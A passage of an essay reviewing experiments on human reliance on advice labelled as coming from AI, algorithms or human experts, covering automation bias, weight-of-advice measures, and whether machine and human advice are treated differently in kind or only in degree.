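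They also looked at what a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, decided in the same disagreements. When the AI was right, this second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as the people who had received its advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with it 53% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had received the advice. The people with advice mostly stuck to their first answers, which preserved their errors as well as their correct judgments and looks a good deal like egocentric discounting of a machine's advice.

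### Wrong advice under a human label

None of this shows that machines mislead people more than other people do. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested that with 265 physicians, 138 in radiology and 127 in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short description, with diagnostic advice already on the screen. The advice was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

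Physicians made worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong, under both labels. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and internal and emergency physicians about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group, although radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the label's effect on accuracy was close to significant (p = 0.081), so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

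Physicians made much the same errors whether a suggested diagnosis was labeled as coming from an AI or a human, which suggests a general tendency to go along with a diagnosis already offered. A researcher who saw only the AI-label group could easily have reported strong automation bias.

Physicians varied a great deal. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both patients for whom they had wrong advice, while 17% diagnosed both correctly. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both and 28% diagnosed both correctly. Gaube and colleagues describe those who got both wrong as susceptible to incorrect advice, but two patients per physician is weak evidence about any individual. The physicians also didn't make a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so someone who missed a broken rib might have missed it without the advice too.

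Less specialised physicians may also gain more from good advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice, and found that physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and was marked on the X-ray. Greater readiness to follow advice would produce both results, because it would help these physicians when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

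### Radiologists who underweight AI

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability that a chest X-ray showed various abnormalities, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes without. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions when they saw them, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

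To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities correctly. Their model works with log odds. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%, and taking logarithms allows separate pieces of evidence to be added together. Leaving out an error term, the model is

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

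An ideal reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist starts at odds of 3 to 1 and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. An ideal reasoner reaches 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. A radiologist with the estimated values reaches about 3.8 to 1, or 79%.

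The 0.26 is not a weight of advice, so it is not comparable to the average of 0.39 from advice-taking experiments. A weight of advice describes an average of the advice and the first estimate, in which more weight on the advice means less on the first estimate. This model instead adds up the evidence from both sources, and an ideal reasoner gives full weight to each.

Underweighting alone cannot explain why a more accurate AI failed to help. Someone who only underweights the AI's prediction adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person never makes worse decisions with the AI than without it. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although both judgments were based on the same X-ray, so they counted some information twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60%, radiologists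 raised their own estimates on average, although the ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The AI's predictions helped when they were confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when they were uncertain.

The estimate of 0.26 depends on the model. A version that assumes radiologists do not double-count gives 0.53 but fits the data worse, and Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister their modelling procedure. Radiologists also differed, and 48% of them improved with the AI. Both estimates suggest that the radiologists underweighted the AI's advice, even though it led them into error on some patients.

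Participants never saw the same predictions labelled as human, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have neglected a colleague's advice just as much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a related study of fact-checking, suggests they might have. It found that people responded too little to AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they underrated the AI. An overconfident person would presumably discount a colleague's advice too.

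### Weak and strong automation bias

People can favour or overweight a machine's advice only if they have something of their own to weigh against it. They do in what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, where they follow the machine despite knowing of evidence against it, but not in weak automation bias, where they never consult the evidence.

Their example of the weak form is a study by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, incorrect advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no decision support, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the error. It would be odd to say those students gave the advice a high weight, because many had little to weigh it against.

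As an example of the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 worsened estimates, 7% of the 560, as automation bias.

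One objection is that the experts may have been unsure of themselves and deferred sensibly to a system they had reason to trust. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust means relying on a system more than its actual abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. They are right to set confidence aside, since the best weight also depends on people's actual errors. But overtrust in this sense means giving the AI too much weight, and the 38 cases show only that following it turned out badly. The ideal judge in the worked example would also have such cases, on a quarter of all questions.

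Comparing the 38 harmful changes with the 29 helpful ones is more informative. If following the AI against their own assessment hurt the experts more often than it helped, they would have done better, at least by that count, to keep their own assessment every time. With only 67 cases, though, a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner after seeing the partner's record. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The experiment showed that players favoured the AI-labelled advice over their own judgement, but whether they overweighted it depends on how good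 the advice was.

### What the weight of advice leaves out

In an omission error, the aid gives no message, so there is no advice to put into the formula. Treating the silence as advice that nothing is wrong doesn't solve the problem. If the operator also believes that nothing is wrong, the first estimate equals the advice and the weight is undefined. If the operator hasn't looked at the gauges, there is no first estimate. Weight of advice therefore can't measure how often Skitka's students missed events that the aid didn't announce.

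Monitoring under workload raises a similar difficulty. In a judge–advisor experiment, the judge has the question and the advice in front of them and nothing else to do, whereas a pilot or a nurse must also decide where to look and for how long. Researchers can still study time pressure by giving the judge a time limit and comparing estimates before and after advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that experts relied more on an AI under time pressure. But when someone fails to check an instrument because three other tasks are competing for their attention, the failure occurs before they weigh any advice. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and argue that an error due to an unreasonable workload is not automation bias, because the contrary evidence was not really accessible.

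When people see the advice before forming a view, researchers can sometimes estimate an average weight by comparing groups. In the engine-fire simulation, 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 75% of those with an automated one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the automated checklist changed the decision of two-thirds of the pilots who would have chosen correctly, since (75 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 0.67. This figure is roughly equivalent to a weight of advice, but it does not distinguish pilots who checked the instruments and then deferred to the checklist from pilots who never checked.

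Asking every pilot for a first estimate would let the researchers calculate a weight of advice for each one. But it would also make the pilots look at the instruments before the advice arrived, which would prevent much of the weak automation bias the researchers wanted to measure.

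## What would count as a difference in kind

As with the pilots who used the automated checklist, the same weight can come from different processes. To tell a difference in process from a difference in amount, it helps to write down what a judge's weight might depend on:

weight = f(a, c, d)

Here a is how accurate the judge expects the advisor to be, c is the judge's confidence in the first estimate, d is the advice distance (the gap between that estimate and the advice), and f is whatever process turns these into a weight.

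Reliance on machines differs from reliance on people only in degree if f is the same for both and the label changes only an input, such as a. It differs in kind if the label changes f. For example, people might average a person's advice with their own estimate but accept or reject a machine's output whole, or a factor might influence them under one label but not the other.

The size of the label difference is a poor guide to whether it is a difference in kind or in degree. A judge who followed the best-weight formula in the earlier worked example would give the machine's advice a weight of 0.8 and the person's 0.5, which is a large difference but only in degree.

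In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) found what look like examples of both a difference in degree and a difference in kind. They ran two experiments simulating industrial process control, in which operators could hand tasks to automation or to a human partner. In the first, operators' trust was related to how they allocated tasks with both partners, but more weakly with the human. In the second, operators were also influenced by how trustworthy they thought they seemed to their partner, but only when that partner was human. An influence that is only weaker for one kind of partner, as in the first experiment, is a borderline case, because the same curve can be steeper in one place than in another.

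### Three views of the machine label

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people apply social rules and expectations to computers without thinking about it. If they are right, people should respond to a machine's advice with habits learned from dealing with other people, including egocentric discounting, and any difference between advice labeled as human and advice labeled as machine should be one of degree.

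The classic evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness. A computer tutored students, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who rated the tutor on the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, as if they were being polite to it, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. Each group had only 10 students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, though participants may also have assumed that the two computers were networked and been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the point about novelty but predicts that the theory that people respond socially to computers will still hold for chatbots, which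 are newer and give more social cues than desktop computers.

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, agree that people apply social norms to machines, but argue that they perceive and react to machines and people somewhat differently. As *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (2021) summarises their review, trust in a person rests on integrity, ability and benevolence. A machine has no intentions, so trust in it rests mainly on what it can do.

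This view predicts a difference in kind. Doubts about an advisor's motives should lower the weight of a person's advice but not a machine's. Most judge–advisor experiments could not detect this difference, because the advisor is a stranger with no reason to mislead anyone. The prediction is also complicated by the fact that people can doubt the motives of a machine's maker, as when someone suspects a shopping assistant of favouring its maker's products. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust in both people and machines as the attitude that an "agent" will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Using one definition for both does not establish that trust works the same way in both.

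A third possibility is that the label is one more cue to the quality of the advice, like "expert" or "novice". Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, come closest to this view. Their participants used a sliding scale to answer questions with two possible answers, then saw advice and could move the slider. The advice was the same under both labels, and everyone read that its source was 80% accurate. When the task was to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph or a person's income bracket, most participants thought an AI would do better than the average person, and they moved the slider more often under the AI label. For spotting sarcasm, 80% thought the average person would do better, and participants moved the slider more often under the human label. Among those who changed their answers, weight of advice was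 distributed similarly under both labels.

Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose that people first decide whether to use the advice, and then how to combine it with their own view. The label affects the first stage through beliefs about who is good at the task. By the definition above, this is a difference in degree, because people go through the same two stages with either advisor.

### The argument for a difference only in degree

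Someone who thinks the label is only a cue to quality can argue as follows:

1. The weight of advice measures reliance on people and on machines on one scale.
2. Changing the label shifts the average weight.
3. Expected accuracy explains the shift.
4. Therefore one process is enough to account for both.

If two judges each move 45% of the way towards the advice, they have given it equal weight in their behaviour, whoever it came from. But the same number need not measure the same thing in both cases. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of weighing stacks of identical blocks on a balance and measuring them with a ruler. The two sets of readings rise together, although one is of mass and the other of height. Similarly, a weight of 0.45 for a machine's advice might reflect a belief that the machine is accurate, while the same weight for a colleague's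 advice might partly reflect a wish not to offend.

The second premise is not always true. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes mixed results in earlier work and growing recent evidence that people use advice equally whether the advisor is artificial or human. Equal use is compatible with the view that the difference is only in degree, since that difference could be zero, but it leaves premise 3 with nothing to explain. Researchers often conclude that two weights are equal when they have only failed to find a significant difference.

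*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that people gave a personal AI and a human expert the same estimated weight, 0.55, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.36 to 0.70 for the AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert. This apparent tie establishes little because the estimates are imprecise. If they were independent, the interval for the difference between them would run from roughly −0.24 to +0.24, which includes the difference of 0.10 that Logg and colleagues found between an algorithm and a person. To show that two weights are practically equal, researchers have to say in advance how small a difference would be negligible, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

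Premise 3 has better support. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), several experiments have found that people rely more on systems when they are told, or see for themselves, that those systems are more accurate. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. The average weight they gave the AI was 0.34, and participants who thought it was 20 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more.

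But this evidence compares people who all had the same machine advisor. Expected accuracy can explain a difference between labels only if it also changes with the label and nothing else that matters does. Kovach and colleagues also asked for these beliefs after the task, so people may have rated the AI more highly because they had followed it. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they updated.

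A label can also change behaviour when people think both partners are equally good. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003), 130 students discussed which items would best help them survive in a desert. All of them received replies from the same set of scripts, but some believed their partner was a computer program and others believed it was a student next door. Although students rated the two partners as equally expert, those who thought they were talking to a person made an average of 11.9 friendly, bossy, deferential or hostile remarks, compared with 2.8 for the others. When the scripted partner was domineering, students tried harder to influence it in return, but only if they thought it was human. The study analysed conversation and not the weight of advice, so it doesn't refute premise 3. But it makes it risky to assume that a label affects behaviour only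 through expected ability.

Premise 3 becomes true by definition if researchers infer expected accuracy from the weight people give to advice, because a higher weight then always counts as evidence of a higher expectation. To test the premise, researchers have to measure people's expectations separately.

### Equal averages from different processes

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that one process may be enough to reproduce the average weights. Two processes may reproduce them as well. Averages can differ only in amount, so two equal averages do not show that people used the advice in the same way.

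Suppose that everyone moves 40% of the way towards a person's advice, but adopts a machine's advice completely on a random 40% of questions and ignores it on the rest. The mean weight of advice is 0.40 in both cases, so the measured difference between human and machine advice is zero. If judge and advisor are equally accurate, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10, the typical error falls from 10 to 7.2 with the person's advice. It stays at 10 with the machine's advice, because people either keep their own estimate or replace it with one that is equally accurate on average.

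Kovach and colleagues' data provide a real example of an average concealing different processes, all with one machine advisor. They compared rules that might describe how people revise a probability. Under one rule, people treat the recommendation as evidence and update as probability theory requires, but with some distortion. Under another, they keep their belief if it already fits the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that does. Under this second rule, someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the person is over 21 stays at 70% when the AI says "more likely over 21", while someone at 20% moves up towards 50%, or towards whatever higher figure they take the recommendation to mean.

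In the pooled data, the second rule captured 95% of the variation that any rule could predict, while the first captured only 42%. But when Kovach and colleagues fitted the rules to each participant separately, they estimated that the first rule described about a third of people better. If people use different processes with the same machine, a label could change how many people use each process without changing anyone's expectations of accuracy.

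Looking beyond a single average helps, but the result can then depend on the scale used. Suppose that after each advisor makes a mistake, the weight on the machine's advice falls from 0.50 to 0.27 and the weight on the person's from 0.27 to 0.12. The mistake seems to have hurt the machine more, since its weight fell by 0.23 and the person's by 0.15. In log odds, however, both fell by about one unit. Pedersen and colleagues make the same point with memory experiments, in which two influences that have additive effects on the strength of a memory can appear to interact in the percentage of words recalled.

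The difference between 0.23 and 0.15 is still a real difference in weight, and it matters to anyone who cares how far people move, but it isn't evidence of a second process. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that some order-preserving change of scale can remove an interaction if the lines on its graph don't cross, but not if they do. If the weight on the machine's advice fell from 0.50 to 0.25 and the weight on the person's advice fell only from 0.40 to 0.35, the machine's weight would start higher and end lower on any such scale.

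### Four tests

These objections suggest four comparisons that are more informative than a difference between two means.

| Test | If the difference is only in degree | Evidence of a difference in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal expectations | The label difference disappears when people expect equal accuracy | A difference remains |
| Preference and weight | Stated preference predicts weight equally well for both | It predicts weight for one and not the other |
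| Mix of responses | People decline, compromise and adopt in the same proportions once expectations are equal | The proportions differ, even if the means match |
| Changing conditions | Errors, difficulty and advice distance act alike on both | A condition matters under one label only, or reverses the order of the two |

It is hard to get people to expect the same accuracy from a human and a machine. Vodrahalli and colleagues described both sources as 80% accurate, and the label still affected how often people changed their answers, presumably because participants did not fully believe the figure. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they expect, or give them enough feedback on both advisors for the expectations to converge. Even then, a person might be sure that a machine is right 80% of the time but only guess that a colleague is.

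For preference, a difference in kind would mean that the link with behaviour is weaker for one advisor than for the other. A weak link alone is not enough, because trust never completely determines reliance. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisors as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones but donated no differently. People with no advisor also made similar donations, so there was little reliance on either advisor for preference to predict.

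People who expect better advice will adopt it more often, so the mix of responses can change without any difference in process. Comparing the proportions therefore tests process only among people with similar expectations. The comparison also needs large samples, because small ones can miss a real difference. Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding of similar distributions rests on the absence of a significant difference.

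Different responses to changing conditions may not establish a difference in kind, because even a reversal that survives every change of scale could come from a single process. Pearson and colleagues (2016), for example, had 126 people choose a route for a military convoy when a human and an automated aid disagreed. Higher workload lowered trust in the automation, while greater perceived risk raised trust in the human. A reaction to surprise could be one process that affects trust in both. Prahl, drawing on a theory first developed to explain how people interpret nonverbal behaviour, argues that people react to the surprise of an error. Prahl also describes the "perfect automation schema", Madhavan and Wiegmann's proposal that people expect machines to be consistent and nearly faultless but expect other people to make mistakes. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation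 Schema* that more recent evidence contradicts this proposal. If people do have these expectations, a machine's error surprises them more, and its advice could lose more weight than a colleague's after the same error even though people judge both in the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record what people expected before the error and check whether equally surprising errors reduce both weights alike.

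## Identical advice under a human and a machine label

Labelling identical advice as human or machine can substantially change how much weight people give it, but the label they favour varies between experiments. In an influential early experiment, people gave more weight to advice labelled as human, while in most later ones they gave more to advice labelled as machine. The human source was an expert in some experiments, a crowd in others and a single unknown participant in others.

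That variety makes it hard to settle on a single figure, but it helps with the test of equal expectations. If a label works by changing how accurate people expect the advisor to be, the label difference should depend heavily on which human the machine is compared with.

### A statistical method and a human expert

Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, had people forecast stock prices and then adjust their forecasts after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, a predicted price and a range meant to contain the true price. One group read that it came from a human expert, and the other that it came from a statistical forecasting method. Both groups' forecasts improved, but the group with the statistical label discounted the advice much more.

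In a second study, participants received advice from two sources at once. The label made no difference to how much the advice influenced them when both sources were described as experts or both as statistical methods. When one was described as an expert and the other as a statistical method, the supposed expert's advice influenced participants much more.

The second result is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of the first, that people just expect statistical methods to forecast stock prices badly. If that were so, two methods should have had less influence than two experts. Perhaps a second source of any kind reassured participants about the first, and the label mattered again only when they could use it to choose between the two. Either way, the effect of the label depended on what other advice participants received, so it can't reflect a fixed view of statistical methods.

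Participants may also have favoured the expert because they reasonably expected a more accurate forecast, which would have little to do with a dislike of machines. Stock prices react to news, and someone might well assume that an expert follows the news while a statistical method only extends past prices.

### An algorithm and other people

Ten years later, Logg and colleagues found the opposite in several experiments with a much less impressive human source. In their body-weight experiment, all 202 participants received the advice "163 pounds". They gave it an average weight of 0.45 when told that an algorithm had calculated it and 0.30 when told that it was other participants' average. Confidence also rose more with the algorithm label. Participants' rating of the chance that their estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth rose from 71% to 80% with that label and from 71% to 75% with the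 human one.

Logg and colleagues then tested tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In one, 215 people predicted where ten songs would place on the next *Billboard* Hot 100 chart, after seeing a graph of each song's earlier positions. The advice was always the average forecast of 275 earlier participants. Half the people read only "An algorithm estimated", followed by the number, while the other half read that the number was an aggregation of 275 other participants' predictions.

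In another experiment, 286 people read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and looked at a photograph of a possible date. They predicted, on a scale of 1 to 100, how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find the date and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The advice was the average of 48 earlier participants' answers. The descriptions of Julia and Mike differed only in their pronouns, so there was presumably no real Julia whose opinion could be used to check the predictions. People still gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

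A further experiment reused the photograph and the 163-pound figure but attributed the figure to "another participant" instead of a crowd. The table shows all four results, with approximate 95% intervals derived from the reported means and test statistics.

| Task | Participants | Human label | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label | Label difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
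| Body weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) |
| Song ranks | 215 | Aggregation of 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) |
| Attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.18) |
| Body weight | 102 | Another participant | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) |

The differences are consistent, and Logg and colleagues preregistered all but the first experiment. The differences are also large compared with the effects of most things that change the weight of advice. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, describing a human advisor in flattering terms instead of neutral ones raised the weight by 0.11, from 0.37 to 0.48.

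The wording of the algorithm label makes the first experiment's result more puzzling. The label mentioned earlier participants' estimates, so a careful reader would have realised that the algorithm had no other information. If participants expected the algorithm to be more accurate, they must have expected it to use those estimates in a better way than taking their mean.

Participants do not seem to have thought much about crowds, either. A crowd deserves more weight than one stranger, so the algorithm's advantage should shrink when the human label describes a crowd. In the two body-weight experiments, however, the label difference was 0.15 both times, and people gave the crowd less weight (0.30) than the single participant (0.35). A real effect of crowd size can't be ruled out, because the first experiment used older people and the second used volunteers from a university, and the comparison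 of the two label differences is uncertain by about 0.17 in either direction. Still, these results give no sign that people worked out how good each source was likely to be.

People's ideas about algorithms may matter more than their attitude to advice in general. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, participants who scored higher on a numeracy test gave more weight to the algorithm's advice (a correlation of 0.21) but, if anything, slightly less to other participants' advice (−0.12). The two correlations differ by more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02). Strictly, a factor that has this effect under only one label would be evidence of a difference in kind. But people who are comfortable with numbers may simply expect algorithms to be more accurate, which would explain the result. It could also be a fluke, since it is one of several correlations the researchers checked.

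Most participants had a reasonable idea of what an algorithm is. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people, some from the experiment with "another participant" and some studying for an MBA, to define the word. 42% described mathematics or calculation, and 26% described a step-by-step procedure. A "statistical forecasting method" is also a calculation, so misunderstanding of the word "algorithm" probably doesn't explain the disagreement with Önkal and colleagues.

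### What researchers expected

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, to predict the results of the matchmaking experiment. The researchers saw the materials, read how to calculate and interpret the weight of advice, and had a better chance of a $100 bonus if they were accurate. On average, they predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but participants had given it 0.11 less (the rounded weights in the table differ by 0.12). Senior researchers and graduate students were wrong by similar amounts.

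The result is embarrassing for the field, and it shows at least that researchers did not already take algorithm appreciation for granted. But the researchers saw both labels side by side, whereas each participant saw only one. Someone who compares "an algorithm" with "48 people" as judges of romantic chemistry may notice that the algorithm is an odd choice, while a participant who sees only the algorithm's number may not. In Önkal and colleagues' second study, too, the label mattered only when people saw both kinds of source.

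### No label at all

A difference in the weight of advice under two labels does not show whether the algorithm label raised the weight, the human label lowered it, or both. The meta-analysis suggests both, since its figure of 0.37 for advisors with a neutral description falls between the 0.30 and 0.45 of the first body-weight experiment, but its tasks are too varied for this to be more than a guess.

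A group that sees the advice with no label would help. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes such a design for financial advice from an AI, an expert or an online community. Some participants see the correct source, some see no source and some see a false one. With the same three sources, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that AI advice was the most sensitive to its label. Participants rated its overall quality about half a standard deviation higher with an expert's label than with none (d = 0.47). Changing the label on expert advice made comparatively little difference.

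In that case, the expert label produced the result, which did not require people to dislike AI. However, these are ratings, and people who rate advice highly do not always follow it. The advice was also in words, so judges had no number to move towards.

### Human estimates presented as an AI's

Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, in *Seeing Things Differently* (2025), used the label "AI" rather than an "algorithm" that averages guesses, and found a somewhat smaller difference. Participants estimated how many cylinders, disks or spheres were in a pictured jar, saw an advisor's estimate, and then gave a final one. Of the 275 participants, 200 read that the advisor was human and 75 that it was an AI, but all the advisors' estimates came from people in an earlier experiment.

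| Objects in the jar | Weight, human label | Weight, AI label | Label difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Disks | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Spheres | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Kumar and colleagues drew the advice for both groups from the same pool, so it was equally good on average, though individual participants did not all see the same numbers. They don't report assigning people to the labels at random, which matters because the groups were very unequal. This makes their comparison a little less secure than those of Logg and colleagues.

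The judge and the advisor often saw the jar from different angles. A view from above is good for counting upright cylinders but poor for counting disks, and a separate group of 200 people had shown that they understood which views were better. Before revising an estimate, each participant saw an empty jar from the advisor's angle. People gave the advice more weight when the advisor had the better view, whether the advisor was labeled a person or an AI. If the two differ only in degree, a cue about the advisor's accuracy should shift the weight in the same direction for both, as it did here.

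Participants gave both advisors less weight than they should have, especially the human. The extra weight they gave the AI did not visibly improve their accuracy. Average errors fell by the same amounts under both labels (0.03 for cylinders, 0.05 for disks and 0.02 for spheres, on a logarithmic scale). For advisors with a much better view, the shortfall may be larger than it appears because of how Kumar and colleagues calculated the ideal weight. They calculated it separately for each question, reset values outside the range from 0 to 1, and compared the results with the observed weights. If an advisor's errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are half as widely spread as the judge's, this method gives an average ideal weight of about 0.66, but the single weight that minimises squared error is 0.8.

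### Advice that contradicts other evidence

Guessing the contents of a jar is very different from the situations that worry automation bias researchers. Two experiments on decisions about teachers came closer. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias here meant adhering more to the algorithm's prediction than to the expert's.

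Neither experiment found it. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and did so to a similar degree whether the prediction supposedly came from an algorithm or an expert.

This result gives no evidence that people favoured the machine, but it doesn't mean they resisted bad advice. Like the physicians who read chest X-rays under two labels, they may follow a human expert's wrong advice just as readily. The result about ethnic background is arguably more worrying. It suggests that people follow advice selectively, when it agrees with a prejudice, and that a machine label neither causes nor prevents this.

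These experiments measured adherence to a prediction rather than weight of advice, and their failure to find a difference does not rule out a small one. But as in Önkal and colleagues' study, the human was an expert and the machine had no advantage.

### When the advice differs too

Newer experiments often compare people's responses to AI and human advisors without holding the advice constant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* is one example, though it is easily mistaken for a label experiment. It reports estimated weights of 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, and 0.65 for "enterprise AI" (a city's own decision-support system). The 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant.

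Each source advised on its own two forecasting tasks, so the advice was not identical. Everyone also met the sources in the same order, with enterprise AI first and the human expert last. A difference between sources could therefore come from the tasks or from how much practice people had had. The estimate for enterprise AI is as imprecise as the other two, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.79. The paper cautions that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the label.

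More surprisingly, the order of the three advisors reverses when the weight of advice is averaged in the usual way. The averages are 0.38 for enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The explanation lies in the arithmetic. The higher figures come from fitting one weight to all the forecasts so as to minimise squared error, and this gives each round an influence proportional to the square of the advice distance:

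fitted weight = sum of (advice distance² × weight of advice) ÷ sum of (advice distance²)

Suppose a judge has a weight of 0.2 in a round where the advice is 10 units away and 0.7 in a round where it is 50 units away. The ordinary average is 0.45. The fitted weight is (100 × 0.2 + 2,500 × 0.7) ÷ 2,600 = 0.68, because the second round counts 25 times as much as the first. Both figures are valid, but the average describes the typical round, while the fitted weight mostly reflects rounds in which the judge and the advisor were far apart. Comparing a fitted weight for a machine in one paper with an average weight for a person in another could easily produce a difference of about 0.2 that comes from the method of calculation rather than the label.

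Live conversations with language models raise a different problem because the models write differently from people. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated AI advisors as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, even though the two kinds of advisor suggested almost the same amounts when they suggested any (£36.70 and £35.90 on average). The ratings were largely unchanged among participants who believed they were chatting with a human, so the preference came mostly from what the models wrote rather than from the AI label. Among those participants, though, reported changes of mind no longer differed between AI and human advice.

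*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* accidentally approximates a label experiment. Participants exchanged messages with a language model or a person who was trying to persuade them of an answer. Of those who talked to the model, 94% recognised it as an AI, which is unsurprising because its messages were about four times as long. Those who talked to a person were about evenly split, with 53% thinking they were talking to an AI. Whether they thought so made no difference to how often the person persuaded them. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because participants chose the labels themselves, and someone who finds a message unconvincing may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. Still, it suggests that believing an advisor is an AI has no large effect on its own once people have an argument to respond to.

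### Does expected accuracy explain the label difference?

The results vary more with the human advisor's standing than with the machine. Advice labelled as a machine's gets about 0.07 to 0.16 more weight than the same advice labelled as coming from other participants. When the human label is an expert, the machine label gets less weight in Önkal and colleagues' first study and has no clear advantage in the experiments with teachers or chest X-rays. This is roughly what to expect if people consider which advisor is likely to be right. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants likewise favoured the advisor they thought better at the particular task. There are exceptions, including Himmelstein and Budescu's 2023 forecasting experiment, which found no difference between the labels. The experiments compared here also differ in many ways besides the human's standing.

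People expect more of algorithms than of their peers. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants about a statistical model for ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Those who compared the model with another participant rated their confidence in the model's estimate at 3.80 on average and in the other participant's at 2.53. The description favored the model, calling it "sophisticated" and the analysts who built it "thoughtful". Logg and colleagues did not measure the weight of advice in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the label difference this expectation explains. The 2024 review *Advice from artificial intelligence* finds that perceived expertise makes people use advice from both human and AI advisors more. It adds that people may also judge the expertise of the company behind the AI, as participants did in a study of retirement investments.

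To find out how much of the difference expectations explain, researchers could split it in two:

label difference = slope × (expected accuracy of the machine − expected accuracy of the person) + remainder

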